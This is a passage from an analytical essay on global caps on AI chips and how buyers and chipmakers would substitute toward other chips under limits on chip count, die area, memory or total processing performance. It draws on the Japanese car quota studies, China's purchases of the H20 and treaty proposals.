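- A B300 would go from about $53,000 to $83,000, an increase of 57%.

Buyers would move towards the B300, and makers would have reason to put still more computing power into each package. If buyers bought 2 million B300s a year instead of 2 million H100s, they would get the computing power of 7.6 million H100s measured by TPP, or about 5 million measured on 16-bit arithmetic.

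Japanese cars kept improving in quality for several years after the restraint began. Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, found that between 1980 and 1985 their price index rose by 49% and an index of their quality rose by 25%. Chips improve much faster than cars. Their 16-bit speed has recently doubled about every 1.4 years, and at that pace a fixed number of new chips would supply eight times as much arithmetic after little more than four years.

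A percentage tax does not push buyers towards more expensive products as a limit on numbers does, because it leaves the relative prices of cheap and expensive products unchanged. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) compares Japanese cars, which were subject to a limit on numbers, with Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25% tariff. Car quality rose substantially, while the change in truck quality was ambiguous. Governments that wanted fewer AI chips sold without pushing buyers towards larger ones could tax chips by value, but they would not know in advance how many chips buyers would purchase.

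A cap on chip numbers would enrich whoever held the permits, and companies that wanted small, cheap chips for running models would have to buy more powerful chips than they needed. The car restraint had similar effects. Feenstra estimated that it added a premium of $434 per car in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984, which went to the Japanese companies. Buyers also valued the extra features at less than the features cost, and the resulting waste came to about $500 per car in 1985.

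The number of chips sold depends on whether dies or packages are counted. Huang said that Nvidia had sold 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI explains that he was counting dies, so the number of packaged chips was 3 million. A rule that counted packages would encourage chipmakers to put more dies in each one.

The Chinese record offers almost no evidence on this form of cap. Before 2026, the export rules did not limit how many permitted chips Chinese buyers could purchase. The January 2026 rule for the H200 included a volume limit, but too few chips arrived for it to have any effect.

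### A limit on wafers or die area

Under a global cap, the H20 would be the worst chip to make, because its silicon could have gone into a chip that does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. Makers would stop producing chips like it and try to get the most computing power from each square millimetre of silicon.

The easiest way to get more computing power from a capped area of silicon is to move to a newer production process. By the Institute for Progress's figures, TSMC's 2-nanometre process fits 313 million transistors into a square millimetre, 2.2 times as many as its 5-nanometre process. If performance rose in proportion, the same area would provide more than twice the computing power. China's SMIC fits only 89 million on its 7-nanometre process. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to refuse a cap that gave both countries equal areas of silicon, since it would leave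 Chinese chipmakers with less than a third as many transistors as TSMC's customers.

If the cap covered only wafers from advanced processes, chipmakers could also put the parts of a chip that communicate with memory and other chips on separate dies made on older equipment.

The Chinese record supports only one part of this prediction, that Nvidia will adjust die size to satisfy a rule. The 2023 density limit forced it to keep the H20's die large. An area limit would instead encourage smaller dies, and the two rules together would limit total processing performance (TPP), which is density multiplied by area.

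Governments could limit memory or packaging instead, which may be easier to monitor. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need. Under a memory limit, the H20 would again be a poor choice for arithmetic, because it uses 20% more memory than an H100.

### A limit on total processing performance

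A cap on the combined TPP of all chips removes the incentives described so far, because splitting a chip in two, joining two dies or moving to a newer process leaves a buyer with the same total TPP. TPP is therefore the hardest of the four units to get around by redesigning chips, but buyers still have three other ways to get more from their allowance.

The most promising substitution is toward memory bandwidth. An H20 supplies eight times as much of it as an H100 for each unit of total processing performance (TPP), so an operator who runs models for a few users at a time could do far more under the same cap on total TPP by using chips like the H20. The H20 would then be an attractive design in its own right. Chinese purchases support this, because companies spent about $17 billion on the H20, whose main strength was memory bandwidth. But some of them had little else to buy, so their spending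 overstates how many would choose it freely.

Buyers could also use their permitted computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's training run reached only about 20% of its H800s' peak speed, and raising that share would use none of a buyer's allowance. DeepSeek also roughly doubled its theoretical speed by training mostly in 8-bit numbers. That gain would not have counted toward a cap on TPP, because TPP adjusts for bit length.

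Chipmakers could also design chips around what the formula counts. It excludes the extra speed a chip gains by skipping zeros, so designers would have a reason to improve that feature. The formula also takes the highest result among a chip's number formats. The B300's 16-bit speed gives a TPP of only 40,000, so its rating of about 60,000 must come from shorter formats. Under a cap, a maker could remove fast formats that its customers seldom used and sell more chips within the same total. Both responses are theoretical, since the export rules never limited total TPP and gave Nvidia no reason to try them.

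### Which unit do actual proposals use?

Most proposals measure computation in some form and none of those below relies on a simple count of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft does three things:

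- it bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3;
- it requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² operations;
- it prohibits clusters larger than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities.

The draft defines one H100e as a TPP of 15,824, almost exactly the figure that estimates of China's purchases use for the H100. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group that hid a cluster that size could not train a large model quickly.

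Scher and colleagues chose this unit because they consider the rate of operations the most relevant property of a chip and memory less important. The Chinese record largely supports this view for training, but not for running models. Their draft partly allows for this with a second limit of 1,280 GB on a cluster's total memory. Under the TPP limit alone, a group could own about 107 H20s without monitoring. The memory limit reduces that to 13. It was meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters, but it also restricts use of the H20's main advantage, its memory.

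The draft covers any chips that could run AI models at that scale, whether or not the maker sells them as AI chips. So buyers could not avoid its limits by switching to graphics cards, as Chinese companies did when they ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s in 2026.

Other proposals use similar units. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have an international agency agree limits on computation, which would then become law in each country that signed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a limit on numbers, because factories would report to an international register how many high-performance chips they make. A chip would qualify as high-performance by its score on standard tests such as MLPerf, which measure how fast it trains and runs real models. Unlike TPP, such tests would give the H20 credit for its memory. But chipmakers could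 learn to adjust their products to the tests, as carmakers did with theirs.

A limit on computation used, unlike one on chips sold, requires measuring that use. Chips that count their own operations in a tamper-proof way do not yet exist. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to put enough into service. Until then, a global cap would have to limit chips instead, or rely on inspectors at data centres to enforce it.

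### How many weaker chips would it take?

Suppose, for illustration, that companies worldwide want 10 million H100e of new chips a year. A global cap allows 2 million H100e of chips above a speed threshold and does not limit chips below it, the best of which is the H20.

The cap leaves a gap of 8 million H100e. Filling it with H20s, at 0.15 H100e each, would take about 53 million chips, about 36 times as many as Chinese buyers got while the H20 was on sale. At $12,000 each, they would cost $640 billion, compared with $224 billion for 8 million H100s at their 2024 price of $28,000.

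Buyers would be unlikely to replace everything. The next table shows results for different diversion ratios, measured in H100e. The main estimate for Chinese buyers is 0.22, and the lowest is 0.13. The last column compares the memory in those H20s with the market researcher TrendForce's forecast for global shipments of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, which was 30 billion gigabits, as quoted by the Institute for Progress.

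| Diversion ratio (H100e) | H20s needed (millions) | Spending on H20s ($bn) | Total arithmetic bought, including the capped chips (million H100e) | Share of 2026 memory output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.3 | 640 | 10.0 | 137% |
| 0.50 | 26.7 | 320 | 6.0 | 68% |
| 0.22 | 11.7 | 141 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 0.13 | 6.9 | 83 | 3.0 | 18% |

Full replacement would take more high-bandwidth memory than the world was expected to produce. Packaging would be an even tighter limit. In the Institute for Progress's model of 2025, Nvidia sells 2.97 million Blackwell chips and 743,000 H100s and uses 63% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. If a Blackwell chip needs about twice as much packaging as an H100 or H20, TSMC's entire capacity that year was enough for about 10.6 million H20s. Even replacement at the Chinese diversion ratio of 0.22 would have required more than that. If packaging capacity grew at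 the rate the Institute expected for the output of American-designed chips, it would be enough for about 20 million H20s in 2026.

The supply of ordinary silicon is probably less of a problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) cites an estimate that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of all chips from the most advanced factories. AI chips are much bigger than phone processors, so their share of the wafers is higher, but factories could still move some capacity to them from other products.

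Without new capacity, chipmakers could still reuse the capacity that the cap freed. Not making 8 million H100s would release enough memory for 6.7 million H20s, which would supply 1 million H100e, or 12.5% of the gap. If the lost chips were B300s, there would be fewer dies and packages to reuse, and the share would be about 8%, using the B300's TPP rating. Chinese buyers filled a larger share of their gap, about 22%, because they could draw on factories serving the whole world.

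But the same 6.7 million H20s would supply almost exactly as much memory bandwidth as 8 million H100s, for about $80 billion instead of $224 billion. Companies that used their chips mainly to answer a few users at a time would lose very little.

Real demand is larger than in the illustration. Rating Blackwell chips by TPP, the Institute for Progress estimated that American companies' chips made in 2025 totaled 13.9 million H100e and projected 26.1 million for 2026. If buyers wanted 26.1 million H100e and the cap remained at 2 million, filling the gap with H20s would take about 161 million chips and four times the world's 2026 memory output.

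### Would substitution empty the cap or soften it?

A critic of caps could argue that a cap would cause a delay of a few years and then stop mattering, because factories expand. TrendForce's figures imply that the output of high-bandwidth memory grew by 27% in 2026. At that rate, it would be enough for 53 million H20s less than two years later, if nobody else used any. The critic could add that chipmakers would design better permitted chips than the H20, and that buyers would have a strong incentive to improve their software.

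The argument is strongest for a limit on the number of chips, because ordinary technical progress would undo that limit even if nobody tried to evade it. It is also strong for a per-chip speed threshold when buyers want to run models, because weaker chips can do much of that work at no extra cost.

The case for expecting substitution is much weaker for training. More memory factories would not change the price of arithmetic on an H20, which was about 2.9 times the H100's. In the illustration, full replacement would cost $640 billion a year, about four times the $155 billion that analysts expected Nvidia to earn from data-centre compute in fiscal 2026. The Chinese purchases are good evidence here, because large companies with money, a strong motive and an adequate supply of H20s from May 2024 still bought only about a fifth of the arithmetic they would otherwise have had. A per-chip threshold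 with a density limit would therefore probably weaken a cap on training without making it ineffective, as long as the density limit also covered small chips.

How long the softening takes depends on the chips companies already own. The Institute's estimates for 2025 and 2026 add up to 40 million H100e, twenty times the annual allowance in the illustration, and Epoch AI thinks AI chips probably last between three and six years. A limit on new production would leave all of these running. Belfield argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. That is true while each new generation makes the last one uneconomic to run, but under a cap, old chips would lose their value more slowly. DeepSeek was still using H800s to train V3 a year after Nvidia had to stop selling them, and most buyers would probably keep using their existing chips for the first few years of a global cap.
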